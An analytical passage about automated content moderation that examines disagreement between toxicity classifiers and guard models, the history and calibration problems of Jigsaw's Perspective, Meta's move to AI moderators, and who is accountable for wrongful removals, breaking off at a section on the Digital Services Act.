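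Classifiers disagree about real articles as well as artificial sentences. Brand-safety services tell advertisers which web pages are suitable for their adverts. *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026) found that two of these services, IAS and DV, disagreed in 32 of the 48 cases where their ratings of a news article could be compared, though this is a small sample.

### Group names, and hate that avoids them

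*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) used four datasets that already had reference labels, so the researchers could count mistakes as well as disagreements. Between March and August 2024, they sent over five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective.

In one test, researchers changed only the word for a group, for example replacing a word for a minority with one for the majority. Most minority words raised the score, although words for Latino people often lowered it. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their counterparts. In another test, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half were labeled "toxic".

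Flagging most mentions of Jewish people is a weakness in a classifier rather than a different standard, because no sensible policy bans them. The cause may be training data, which also seems to have led OpenAI's model to mark the phrase "all immigrants" as hate. In HateXplain, one of the four datasets, 85% of the sentences that used neutral words for the minorities in this test were labelled as hate speech.

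The services also missed a lot of hate that contained no slur or obvious group name, such as a text claiming that a person's worth depends on how much melanin is in their skin. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of such implicit hate, they missed between about a third and three quarters of the hateful texts. Positive words such as "lucky" and "health" contributed to some of these mistakes.

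The audit also helps to separate a weak classifier from one that is merely stricter or more lenient. The first column below shows how often a randomly chosen hateful comment scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. This measure, called AUC, doesn't depend on the threshold, and guessing would give 50%. The figures are for Civil Comments, a set of longer comments written by people:

| Service | AUC | Acceptable comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
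|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 97.4% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Perspective | 97.2% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Google | 67.4% | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Amazon's service and Perspective ranked the comments equally well, but Perspective missed over twice as many hateful ones and wrongly flagged fewer than half as many acceptable ones. A customer could bring their verdicts closer together by changing a threshold. The auditors seem to have used a threshold of 0.5 for every service, so the gap doesn't show that the two providers weigh the two kinds of mistake differently. Google's service ranked the comments badly, which changing the threshold can't fix.

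### Weakness, chance or a different standard

Even two equally accurate classifiers from the same company can disagree by chance. For *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024), Gomez, Machado and colleagues trained one toxicity model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines some of the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 35 copies that were about as accurate as the published version.

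For 34% of the test texts, at least two of the 35 copies disagreed. On average, any two copies disagreed about 8.3% of the texts, which is a better guide to how much depends on luck because a platform normally uses just one copy. For a second model, with 16 copies, the figures were 24% and 6.9%. Copies sometimes disagreed even about texts on which all the human annotators had agreed.

These models were small by today's standards and many of the texts were chosen to be difficult, so newer models may vary less on ordinary posts. Still, 7% or 8% is not trivial compared with the disagreement between different models. Oesterling and colleagues found that any two of five language models gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of chatbot replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances. The two studies used different texts and models, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't be valid, but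 some of the disagreement between systems could come from chance.

Three tests would help to tell the explanations apart:

| Test | If one system is weaker | If chance caused the difference | If the standards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain both with new random seeds | The difference mostly remains | The difference often disappears | The difference mostly remains |
| Give both the same written policy | The difference mostly remains | The difference mostly remains | The difference shrinks |
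| Check each verdict against that system's own rules | One verdict breaks them | A verdict may break them | Both verdicts fit them |

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial classifier or check it against rules its maker hasn't published. The second test is easier for them to try, but only on systems that accept a written policy.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* comes closest to doing so. Its researchers gave Llama Guard 4 a thousand posts from verified news outlets, universities and similar organisations, none of which human annotators considered unsafe. Llama Guard flagged 15.3% of them using its own categories. Given Bluesky's policy instead, it flagged 4.5%, while Llama 4 Scout, the general-purpose model it is based on, flagged 2.0%. So most of the gap between the two models on these posts came from the policy.

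On a random sample of Bluesky posts, the new policy helped much less. Llama Guard's F1 rose from 0.14 to 0.24, still well below the general-purpose model's 0.44. Llama Guard may be bad at following any policy other than the one it was trained on, in which case part of the remaining gap reflects a weakness in the model, at least for this job.

The same study also gave two capable general-purpose models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, Bluesky's full policy. They usually chose the same label, but when they didn't, they tended to cite different rules. Gemma labeled a crude insult aimed at both Christ and the reader "intolerance" because it targeted Christians, while Qwen labeled it "rude" because of its language. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better in each dispute, but they agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (kappa 0.27). This is the best evidence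 that some disagreement comes from defensible readings of a rule rather than from one model's incompetence, but it is limited because the rules a model cites may not be what produced its verdict.

Disagreements can also run mostly in one direction. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) had two LLM judges assess 3,534 answers from medical chatbots. GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 answers unsafe that Claude Sonnet 5 called safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. Random errors would have been split more evenly. The small GPT model may have applied a stricter standard or repeatedly misread the answers.

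By contrast, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 disagreed about only 14 of 200 chatbot replies, seven in each direction, when *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) used them to sort the replies into refusals and compliance. Whether a chatbot refused is a clearer question than whether its answer is harmful. But classifiers can also agree fairly well about harm. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), three LLM judges had a kappa of 0.75 on 9,450 responses.

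A classifier's weakness is easiest to show when its labels contradict its own definitions. *Bielik Guard* reports that a small version of Llama Guard 3 had a precision of only 7.8% on Polish text, and argues that over 92% of the texts it flagged were safe by Llama Guard's own definition. If so, a difference in taxonomy can't explain the result. A less clear case comes from *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), where Llama Guard flagged refusals such as "I can't help you make a firearm untraceable". The paper suggests that Llama Guard uses a broader criterion, which also covers replies that mention a harmful topic. That describes its behaviour, but I would not treat it as evidence of a considered standard, because it is hard to see why anyone would choose to block a refusal.

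### Imitating three guard models

*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 often disagreed about the same request or reply in conversations about images. The paper suggests that the guard models differ in both ability and criteria. To reproduce the criteria, the researchers trained a model on the verdicts of all three, then added three small classifiers, called heads, each trained to predict one guard model's verdicts. In the largest version of the model, the heads matched their guard models' verdicts on 90% of items for Llama Guard 4, 87% for Qwen3Guard and 81% for GuardReasoner-VL.

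Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that their model captured distinct standards of judgment. The heads do show that the verdicts follow patterns, since no head could predict a guard model's verdicts on doubtful cases if they were random each time.

But a pattern in what a guard model flags doesn't necessarily reflect a standard. If the model flagged nearly every text about Jewish people, a head could learn to do the same. Chance in training can also leave a lasting pattern, because a finished model keeps the quirks its random seed gave it. Qwen3Guard had the further disadvantage of processing only text. If someone uploads a photo of a pipe bomb and asks "How do I make this?", Qwen3Guard receives only the question, which is harmless without the photo.

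The guard models also differed a lot in measured ability. On seven tests involving images, Llama Guard 4 had an average F1 of 45.1 out of 100, compared with 73.6 for GuardReasoner-VL. Yet the heads matched Llama Guard 4's verdicts most often, so a model can evidently be predictable without being good at the task.

In a more demanding test of their simple models of language-model labellers, Oesterling and colleagues used each simple model to find the features behind an "unsafe" label, then had GPT-4o edit those features out. The labeller's new verdict matched the simple model's prediction in a majority of cases. This is better evidence that the features influenced the verdict, although GPT-4o sometimes just added a disclaimer. The test still can't show whether anyone intended those features to matter.

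### When the system has no name

Suppose one site removes the worker's post about the shift manager and another leaves it up. The worker probably can't find out which classifier either site uses. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Facebook, Instagram and X don't make clear which models they use. Fasching thinks it "highly likely" that the platforms use, or are seriously considering, systems like the seven in the study.

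Lelkes says there that technology companies have become the arbiters of online speech "without any consistent standard". The study supports only the narrower claim that the companies' systems don't share a standard. Each system could still apply its own standard consistently, and a workers' forum and a children's homework site have good reasons to want different standards.

The worker doesn't know what to object to. If the classifier mistook a quotation for an attack, a moderator can correct the mistake. If the site bans every written-out slur, the worker can argue against the rule or post somewhere else. But if the verdict depended on the random seed used in training, the worker has no reasoning to dispute, because an equally accurate copy trained with a different seed might have kept the post. Gomez and colleagues point out that nobody can detect this dependence by testing the deployed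 model alone.

The platform is in a better position, because it can run a second classifier and send disputed posts to a moderator. Data from Wang and colleagues suggest that this would find many of the doubtful cases. They tested their three guard models on two labeled datasets. Of the requests that all three models passed, 2.7% were labeled "unsafe", compared with 96.5% of those that all three flagged and 55.8% of those on which the models disagreed. A second classifier costs money and won't catch mistakes that both systems make, such as flagging a post because it contains the word "gay". But it could lead a moderator to review the worker's post before the site deletes it.

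## What happened when one toxicity score became the standard?

Jigsaw's toxicity classifier, Perspective, launched in February 2017, and newspapers including the *New York Times* and *El País* soon adopted it, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by Gamergate, an online harassment campaign. By 2021, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. It was free, returned results in about a tenth of a second and eventually covered 18 languages.

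Researchers liked it for the same reasons. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 tested it as a classifier. Others relied on its scores, 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The remaining 18 were critiques. Teams had good reason to use the same score as earlier teams, since it made their results look comparable, but they also took on Jigsaw's value judgments, often without mentioning them.

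### Rude, or likely to drive people away

In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic if it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. Under this definition, silencing people is the main harm of abuse. Jigsaw supported this view with a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed.

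Hartmann and colleagues cite later evidence against the link between toxic comments and people leaving. In one experiment, people spent less time on social media when researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. On Twitter, toxic conversations attracted more replies than others. Jigsaw could still be right, because a toxic comment can drive away its target while attracting other people, and average time spent wouldn't show that the target had left. Someone therefore has to decide whose departure counts. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

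Rieder and Skop found that the instructions for annotators used a different definition, which covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". The public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make readers leave, while either is enough under the instructions. The post about the shift manager's slur isn't rude, so it isn't toxic under the public definition. An annotator following the instructions could still mark it as toxic, because seeing the word might make a reader leave.

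At least ten crowd workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it, and Jigsaw merged their answers into one label. Jigsaw didn't publish who the workers were.

Jigsaw built a second set of scores from 16 million comments moderated by the *New York Times*. The newspaper's moderators had tagged comments for their own use, with labels such as "inflammatory". Bassey Etim, a former *Times* community editor, told Rieder and Skop that the tags would probably have been more fine-grained if the team had known how they would be used. One of the scores predicts whether the *Times* would reject a comment. Other news sites use it to promote high-quality discussion, and so adopt the *Times*'s idea of quality.

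### What a score of 0.7 meant

In documentation reproduced by the software company ModsysML, Jigsaw says a score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten people would consider the comment toxic. But according to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset in which half the texts were toxic, and few real websites have that proportion.

Suppose that in such a dataset, texts scoring 0.7 are toxic in seven cases out of ten, which gives odds of 7 to 3. On a website where only 10% of comments are toxic, there are nine acceptable comments for each toxic one. If both kinds otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds for the same score become 7 to 27:

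7 ÷ (7 + 27) = 21%

If 1% of comments are toxic, the figure is about 2%.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, found a similar gap in tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 election. When a tweet scored 0.7, there was only about a 20% chance that most of the five annotators would call it toxic. The annotators differed widely in strictness, marking between 12 and 103 of the same 1,000 tweets as toxic, so another group might have produced a different figure. Perspective still ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of about 90%. The mistake was to read its scores as probabilities, as *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) did when it called them "calibrated" and took anything above 0.5 to be more than 50% likely to be harmful.

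Users also had to choose a threshold. One candidate in the British election received two tweets scoring above 0.8 and ten scoring above 0.7, so lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 would multiply the reported abuse by five for that candidate. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) chose its threshold by testing values in steps of 0.01 against human ratings of 16,000 Reddit comments, and deliberately favoured precision over recall. Other users could accept a default, such as the 0.8 threshold for rejecting a comment in the Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, the guide to a plug-in for news sites.

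Thresholds varied most when researchers filtered training data for language models. Jigsaw's documentation recommends 0.9 or 0.95 for this, because lower thresholds increase the risk of bias. The DeepMind paper *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) used 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and acknowledged that such low thresholds could interfere with Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used 0.5. About 4% of the text samples in its corpus scored above 0.5, but about 26% scored 0.2 or more, so DeepMind's highest threshold would have removed over six times as many samples.

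### Retrained without notice

Jigsaw retrained the model from time to time, which was sensible because people invent new slurs and coded insults. But users couldn't go back to an earlier version, and Jigsaw said it couldn't announce every update.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of about 100,000 sentence openings for a language model to continue. Its creators had scored the openings with Perspective in 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% drop, though their own counts give 46%. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way.

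Many of the changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. A sentence containing the word "assloads" rose from 0.14 to 0.60. The new version was probably better, but its scores couldn't be compared with the old ones. A recently published paper had reported a worst-case toxicity of 33.2% for one technique for making language models less toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs, the figure was 23.6%. Someone comparing a new technique with the published figure could have credited the new technique with an improvement that came from Jigsaw's update.

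Rescoring also changed rankings. HELM, a benchmark from Stanford, had scored 37 language models at different times over about six months. After rescoring, 24 models changed places on its main toxicity measure, although only 13 had different results. An OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd because the share of its outputs rated toxic fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so a buyer who wanted one of those could still have relied on the old ranking. Further down, the models' scores were so close that a small change in the classifier could reorder them.

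### Identity terms, dialect and German

An early version of Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had already checked that the annotators' labels were accurate. But most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic, so the model learned to react to the word "gay", much as OpenAI's model learned to react to "all immigrants".

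Jigsaw responded by adding harmless text from Wikipedia. According to slides hosted by Data Council, it added 4,620 examples to the existing 127,820. To measure the bias, Jigsaw chose 51 identity terms. Rieder and Skop point out that the list covered ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability but had no terms for class. Choosing the terms meant deciding which groups to check, and a good result on the list is little evidence of how groups that aren't on it fare.

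The fix didn't remove the problem. Jigsaw still warned in its documentation that words such as "black", "muslim" and "gay" sometimes raised the score. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that German text scored consistently higher than text in other languages, in Twitter conversations and in randomly chosen Wikipedia summaries. The Wikipedia result is more persuasive because German encyclopedia entries are unlikely to be more toxic than French ones. In another test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

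Perspective also flagged African American English too often. Outsiders could measure this, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was the choice of annotators, their instructions or the comments Jigsaw collected. Each cause would need a different remedy.

Perspective also did poorly on posts like the one about the shift manager. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports a test in which Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of texts that condemned hate speech by quoting or directly mentioning it. Jigsaw may have retrained the model since then, so the figures may not hold for later versions.

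### Filtering the training data and grading the result

Developers of language models used Perspective to remove training text that it scored as toxic, then used it again to score what the trained models wrote. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this made the evaluation circular.

Suppose the filter removes most posts in which people report racist abuse at work, because the posts contain slurs. The model then learns little about how people describe such abuse and tends to change the subject when users bring it up. Perspective gives these evasive answers low toxicity scores, so the model does well on the evaluation even though the filter's mistake has made it worse for people who need to talk about racism.

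Research supports parts of this story. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that filtering out toxic text made models less likely to produce such text, but also worse at recognising it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2, an early language model, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text badly. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high after another method was applied at its strongest setting.

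Hartmann and colleagues cite this study as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes the speech of marginalised groups. The study shows that biased toxicity labels can do this kind of damage, but it doesn't test Perspective filtering directly, because Xu and colleagues used human labels from a dataset Jigsaw had released and didn't filter a training corpus with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the loop as a whole is qualitative, so nobody knows how much the loop has affected the chatbots people use today.

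Researchers can avoid this circularity by asking people to judge the outputs, as the DeepMind team did. But relying on Perspective remained common. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), a replication study, still used it to score all its models' outputs a few months before the shutdown. The paper lists the possible bias against African American English among the tool's limitations.

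### Better documented than its rivals

Jigsaw published model cards, training data, papers on its methods, and its own findings of bias. It also ran a public competition to reduce that bias. Critics could catch the mismatch between the definition and the labelling instructions only because Jigsaw had released both. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism isn't evidence that Perspective was worse than tools outsiders can't inspect. Perspective also did better than academic hate speech models in realistic tests, though it still did badly.

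The openness had limits. Rieder and Skop found only one public model card, for the English toxicity score, and could not fully determine what was in the main training set.

Some of the blame belongs to researchers who used Jigsaw's toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility without saying that these differ from toxicity. Researchers in one study compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of Congress, and no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because the model would always make some mistakes.

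### After December 31

In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google decided to stop the project. Jigsaw is ending the service on December 31, 2026, and says there is now less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It won't help users move to another one. After the service ends, nobody will be able to rescore old texts or check published results that depend on it.

To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues used Perspective to score 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026. Researchers can use this archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts, but not to score other texts. The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, some of which may disappear from their original sources. Each score has only a date because Perspective gave no public version number. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw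 to release the models and annotation guidelines.

They also propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Give every version a permanent name and record it with each result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Context | Take account of who is speaking, to whom and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Return a score that reflects how far people agree |
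| Languages | Test each language and report the results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool free of any one company, and never let it grade models trained on its own labels |
| Transparency | Publish the model, training data and labelling scheme |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities affected, and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Let independent auditors test the tool, and publish what changed as a result |
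| Sustainability | Find several funders, so that one can leave without ending the project |

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier meets the first two. Detoxify, a popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI offers its moderation service under a name that always points to the latest model, so the model behind the name can change. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let users supply their own policy, but users rarely keep track of prompt versions.

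Hartmann and colleagues' verdict seems too harsh on models that people can download. A research team can keep a copy of Llama Guard, publish the exact prompt and repeat the measurement years later, which was never possible with Perspective. It is harder for the team to show that the prompt measures what their paper says it does. Hartmann and colleagues based their verdict on how the tools are built and documented, and didn't test any classifier against their list.

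Meeting all ten requirements would be expensive, and they don't estimate the cost. Some also create new problems. For example, a tool that considers context needs personal information about writers and the people they mention, including people who already face abuse.

Hartmann and colleagues would replace the single toxicity score with several scores, each measuring a different construct. One might measure whether a writer is attacking someone, and another whether the text contains a slur. The post about the shift manager would score low on the first and high on the second, and a site that wanted to remove it would have to say which score it was acting on.

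## Why do the verdicts look objective, and who answers for them?

Even when a site tells a writer the score it acted on, which is more than most sites disclose, the score can look like an objective measurement, because most numbers in daily life come from clocks, scales and thermometers. The historian Theodore Porter wrote in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that quantification is "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". He argued that officials rely on numbers most when outsiders distrust their personal judgment. Social media companies, which politicians regularly accuse of bias, are in much the same position.

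### What makes a verdict look like a measurement

Decimal places help make the verdicts look objective. A classifier might give the post about the shift manager's slur a score of 0.6142, although an equally accurate copy trained with another random seed could put the post on the other side of the threshold. The extra digits come from the software's arithmetic and have nothing to do with how many people would agree with the verdict.

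The label "safe" sounds like it describes a property of the text, as it does for drinking water. For a guard model that checks only four categories of harm, "no match in four categories" would be more accurate.

The term "ground truth" comes from mapping, where someone who thinks a patch on an aerial photograph is a wheat field can go there and look. Annotators who split two to one over a quoted slur can't settle their disagreement that way, so the majority decides the label. Calling that label "ground truth" hides the vote. In accuracy tables, every verdict that differs from the majority's label then counts as an error.

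This vocabulary is sometimes accurate. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes software that looks for near-identical copies of images, videos and links that the company has already found to break its rules. Whether two images match is close to a question of fact, even if deciding that the original broke the rules required judgment.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes

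In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram over the next few years, and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that supply its moderators. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that language models replaced about half of human moderation requests in 2025, and that Meta wanted to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, also reports that AI does half the reviewing, but the headline applies the 90% to staff instead of requests. The two percentages could differ because the remaining requests may take longer to review.

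Meta says that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. The statement doesn't include how many mistakes people made, so the size of the improvement is unclear. If people were wrong about 10 posts in 100, the new systems would be wrong about 8.7.

It also leaves out who decided what counted as a mistake, which Meta discloses on other pages of its website. *False Positive Volume* defines a mistaken removal as removing content that complied with Meta's Community Standards. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta tests each system by comparing its decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". So a decision counts as a mistake when it differs from how these reviewers interpret Meta's rules.

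That is a reasonable way for a company to check its own staff, but the count depends on the rules. Suppose ordinary reviewers and a model judge the same 1,000 posts, and the senior reviewers' answers count as correct. Twenty of the posts quote a slur to condemn it. The model keeps all 20, and the ordinary reviewers remove them:

| | If quoting a slur is allowed | If quoting a slur is banned |
|---|---|---|
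| Reviewers' mistakes | 100 | 80 |
| Model's mistakes | 87 | 107 |
| Model compared with reviewers | 13% fewer | 34% more |

The decisions are the same in both columns, so "13% fewer mistakes" is meaningless until someone specifies the rule for counting mistakes. The model wouldn't necessarily do worse in practice if Meta banned quotation, because Meta would presumably instruct it differently.

The claim is easier to believe for some kinds of content than for others. Meta says that in early tests, its AI stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. Whether a web page is stealing passwords is a factual question, and a victim, a moderator and Meta would all answer it the same way. They might disagree about an insult aimed at a politician, but a single average covers both kinds of content.

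The Decoder also reports that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. A model trained this way can outperform most of those reviewers, because their individual mistakes partly cancel out. But it will also learn any interpretation of the rules that most of them shared.

### What the employees said

In November 2026, Meta employees described the change to the Guardian, as Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. They also said some teams have only half or two thirds of their former staff. One employee called the situation "really a mess" and described trying to reach colleagues about a problem and finding that their whole team no longer existed.

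Meta replied with the 13% figure and said that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules, that claims of political bias in enforcement are baseless, and that people can appeal. Equal rules would address a complaint about favouritism, but the employees Harrison Dupré quoted were complaining about nuance, staffing and how hard it is to get a mistake corrected.

The employees spoke anonymously, and some may fear for their jobs. Meta has a great deal of money at stake. The Financial Times puts the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, though the company says its reason is quality. Both accounts could also be accurate. Suppose that people were wrong 10% of the time in every language. The new system is wrong 8% of the time in the languages that make up nine tenths of the decisions, and 15% of the time in the rest:

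0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%

Mistakes fall by 13% overall but rise by 50% for people who write in the smaller languages. Error rates for each language and policy would show whether something like this has happened.

### Do people think software is neutral?

Critics often assume that the public trusts a machine's verdict because it comes from a machine. Experiments give this idea mixed support.

The most striking result in its favour comes from *Common Sense or Censorship* (Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal. Participants saw a case in which a person or an algorithm had deleted a post for hate speech or profanity. They got a specific explanation, a link to the site's guidelines or no explanation. Against the researchers' expectations, people rated the algorithm's decisions as more transparent than a person's,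 especially when they got no explanation. Linking to the guidelines reduced trust and made the outcome seem less fair.

*Shall AI Moderators Be Made Visible?* (Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues, 2022) gives contrary evidence. Participants spent two days on a simulated social network, where they saw moderated comments, some plainly abusive and others ambiguous. The site attributed the moderation to other users or to an AI, or didn't name a source. When it was attributed to an AI rather than to other users, participants saw less accountability in the system and trusted the decision less, especially for the ambiguous comments. Ratings of fairness and objectivity didn't differ.

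*When AI Moderates Online Content* (Molina and Sundar, 2022) may explain why the results vary. Its 676 participants judged decisions about hate speech and posts that hinted at suicide. On average, they trusted AI as much as they trusted people, but those who associated machines with accuracy and objectivity trusted it more, and those who thought machines can't make subjective judgments trusted it less.

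People's view of a moderation decision's legitimacy may also depend less on who made it than on whether they agree with it. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) showed American Facebook users a series of decisions randomly attributed to contractors, algorithms, expert panels or juries of users. The users considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision made a bigger difference.

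So the claim that people simply take software to be neutral is too strong, and the one study here that compared ratings of objectivity found no effect. But these experiments varied who the moderator was. They didn't test whether "toxicity: 0.87" persuades people more than "probably toxic", or whether an accuracy table reassures a buyer. Engineers, customers and moderators see the scores, but ordinary users rarely do. The nearest evidence on how scores affect the people who see them is research showing that risk scores influence judges.

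### One wrong block, four organisations

Helen Nissenbaum described how computing weakens responsibility in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of the cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of software errors. Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability:

- **Many hands.** So many people contribute to a system that no single person seems to have caused the harm.
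- **Bugs.** People treat software errors as inevitable, like bad weather, and so as nobody's fault.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** Staff blame the machine for a decision that people delegated to it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim the rights to their software but disclaim responsibility for what it does.

To see the first barrier, suppose the workplace post goes through a typical supply chain. A forum for workers runs on software from a company that hosts online communities. The company uses a classifier from a provider, which bought its labels from a labelling firm. The classifier scores the post at 0.6, and the software deletes it.

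| Organisation | What it did | What it can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling firm | Marked quoted slurs as hateful | "We followed the provider's guidelines" |
| Provider | Trained the model on those labels | "We supply a score, and customers decide what to do with it" |
| Host | Left the threshold at 0.5 | "That was the default, and any forum can change it" |
| Forum | Switched on automatic removal | "We don't know how the classifier works" |

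Any of the last three could have saved the post by choosing differently, and so could the labelling firm if it had questioned the guidelines. The writer can complain only to the forum, whose volunteers know the least about what went wrong. Even if they restore the post, the next person who quotes a slur will have the same problem.

Meta has fewer outside parties to blame, since it writes the rules, runs the platform and now builds the model. But contractors' past decisions may influence verdicts long after the contractors have left, and nobody can ask them to explain those decisions. The Decoder reports that Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. In tests of labelling models, other researchers found that swapping models can change verdicts under the same policy. A user whose post was removed the week of the switch would have no way of knowing whether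 the switch was the cause.

The second barrier appears in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), which says a bug more than doubled the number of wrongly removed items for "a very brief period" in late 2025. The summary doesn't say how long the period was, how many people lost posts or which team had approved the change. If contractors had doubled their wrongful removals, someone would presumably have asked who trained them.

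Years of leaks, campaigns and journalism had made people aware that platforms' rules on speech are political choices. In *Algorithmic Content Moderation*, Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach (2020) warn that automation could hide this again by making moderation look like a technical problem that better accuracy will solve. The 13% claim shows how this can happen, because it turns a debate about whether Meta's rules are right into one about how often its software follows them.

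Responsibility can still be assigned. Nissenbaum recommended explicit standards of care for people who build software, and strict liability for some of the harm it causes, meaning that a producer has to pay even if nobody can prove negligence. A similar rule would suit the forum's supply chain. The organisation that switches on automatic removal should answer to the writer, because it decided that no person needed to look. This would be fair to a group of volunteers only if the provider told them how its annotators treated quoted slurs.

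### The case for software

Human moderators have hidden values too, and nobody publishes their thresholds either. A contractor who removes the workplace post may have followed the rule, misread it, or disliked the writer's tone, and may not know which. In the studies of annotators, people's beliefs affected their labels even when everyone saw the same text.

Software is also much easier to test than human moderators are. Fasching and Lelkes needed over a million nearly identical sentences for their comparison. No moderator would review that many, and anyone who did would soon notice the pattern. An auditor can rerun a post through a model with one word changed, which doesn't work on a person who remembers the first version. When a test reveals a problem, the company can correct it everywhere at once instead of retraining thousands of people.

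Meta says the new systems also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier methods covered about 80 languages. The new systems can also take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, which harms the people who have to look at it.

I find the argument about testing convincing, but it applies only to software that outsiders are allowed to test. Fasching and Lelkes examined services that anyone can pay to use, whereas researchers can't send a million sentences through the system that Meta runs on Facebook. Without that access, one bad interpretation still affects everybody, because automation applies the same rules to everyone, but only the company can test the system to find it.

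### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the most developed attempt to make platforms explain their decisions, and three of its articles are the most relevant here.

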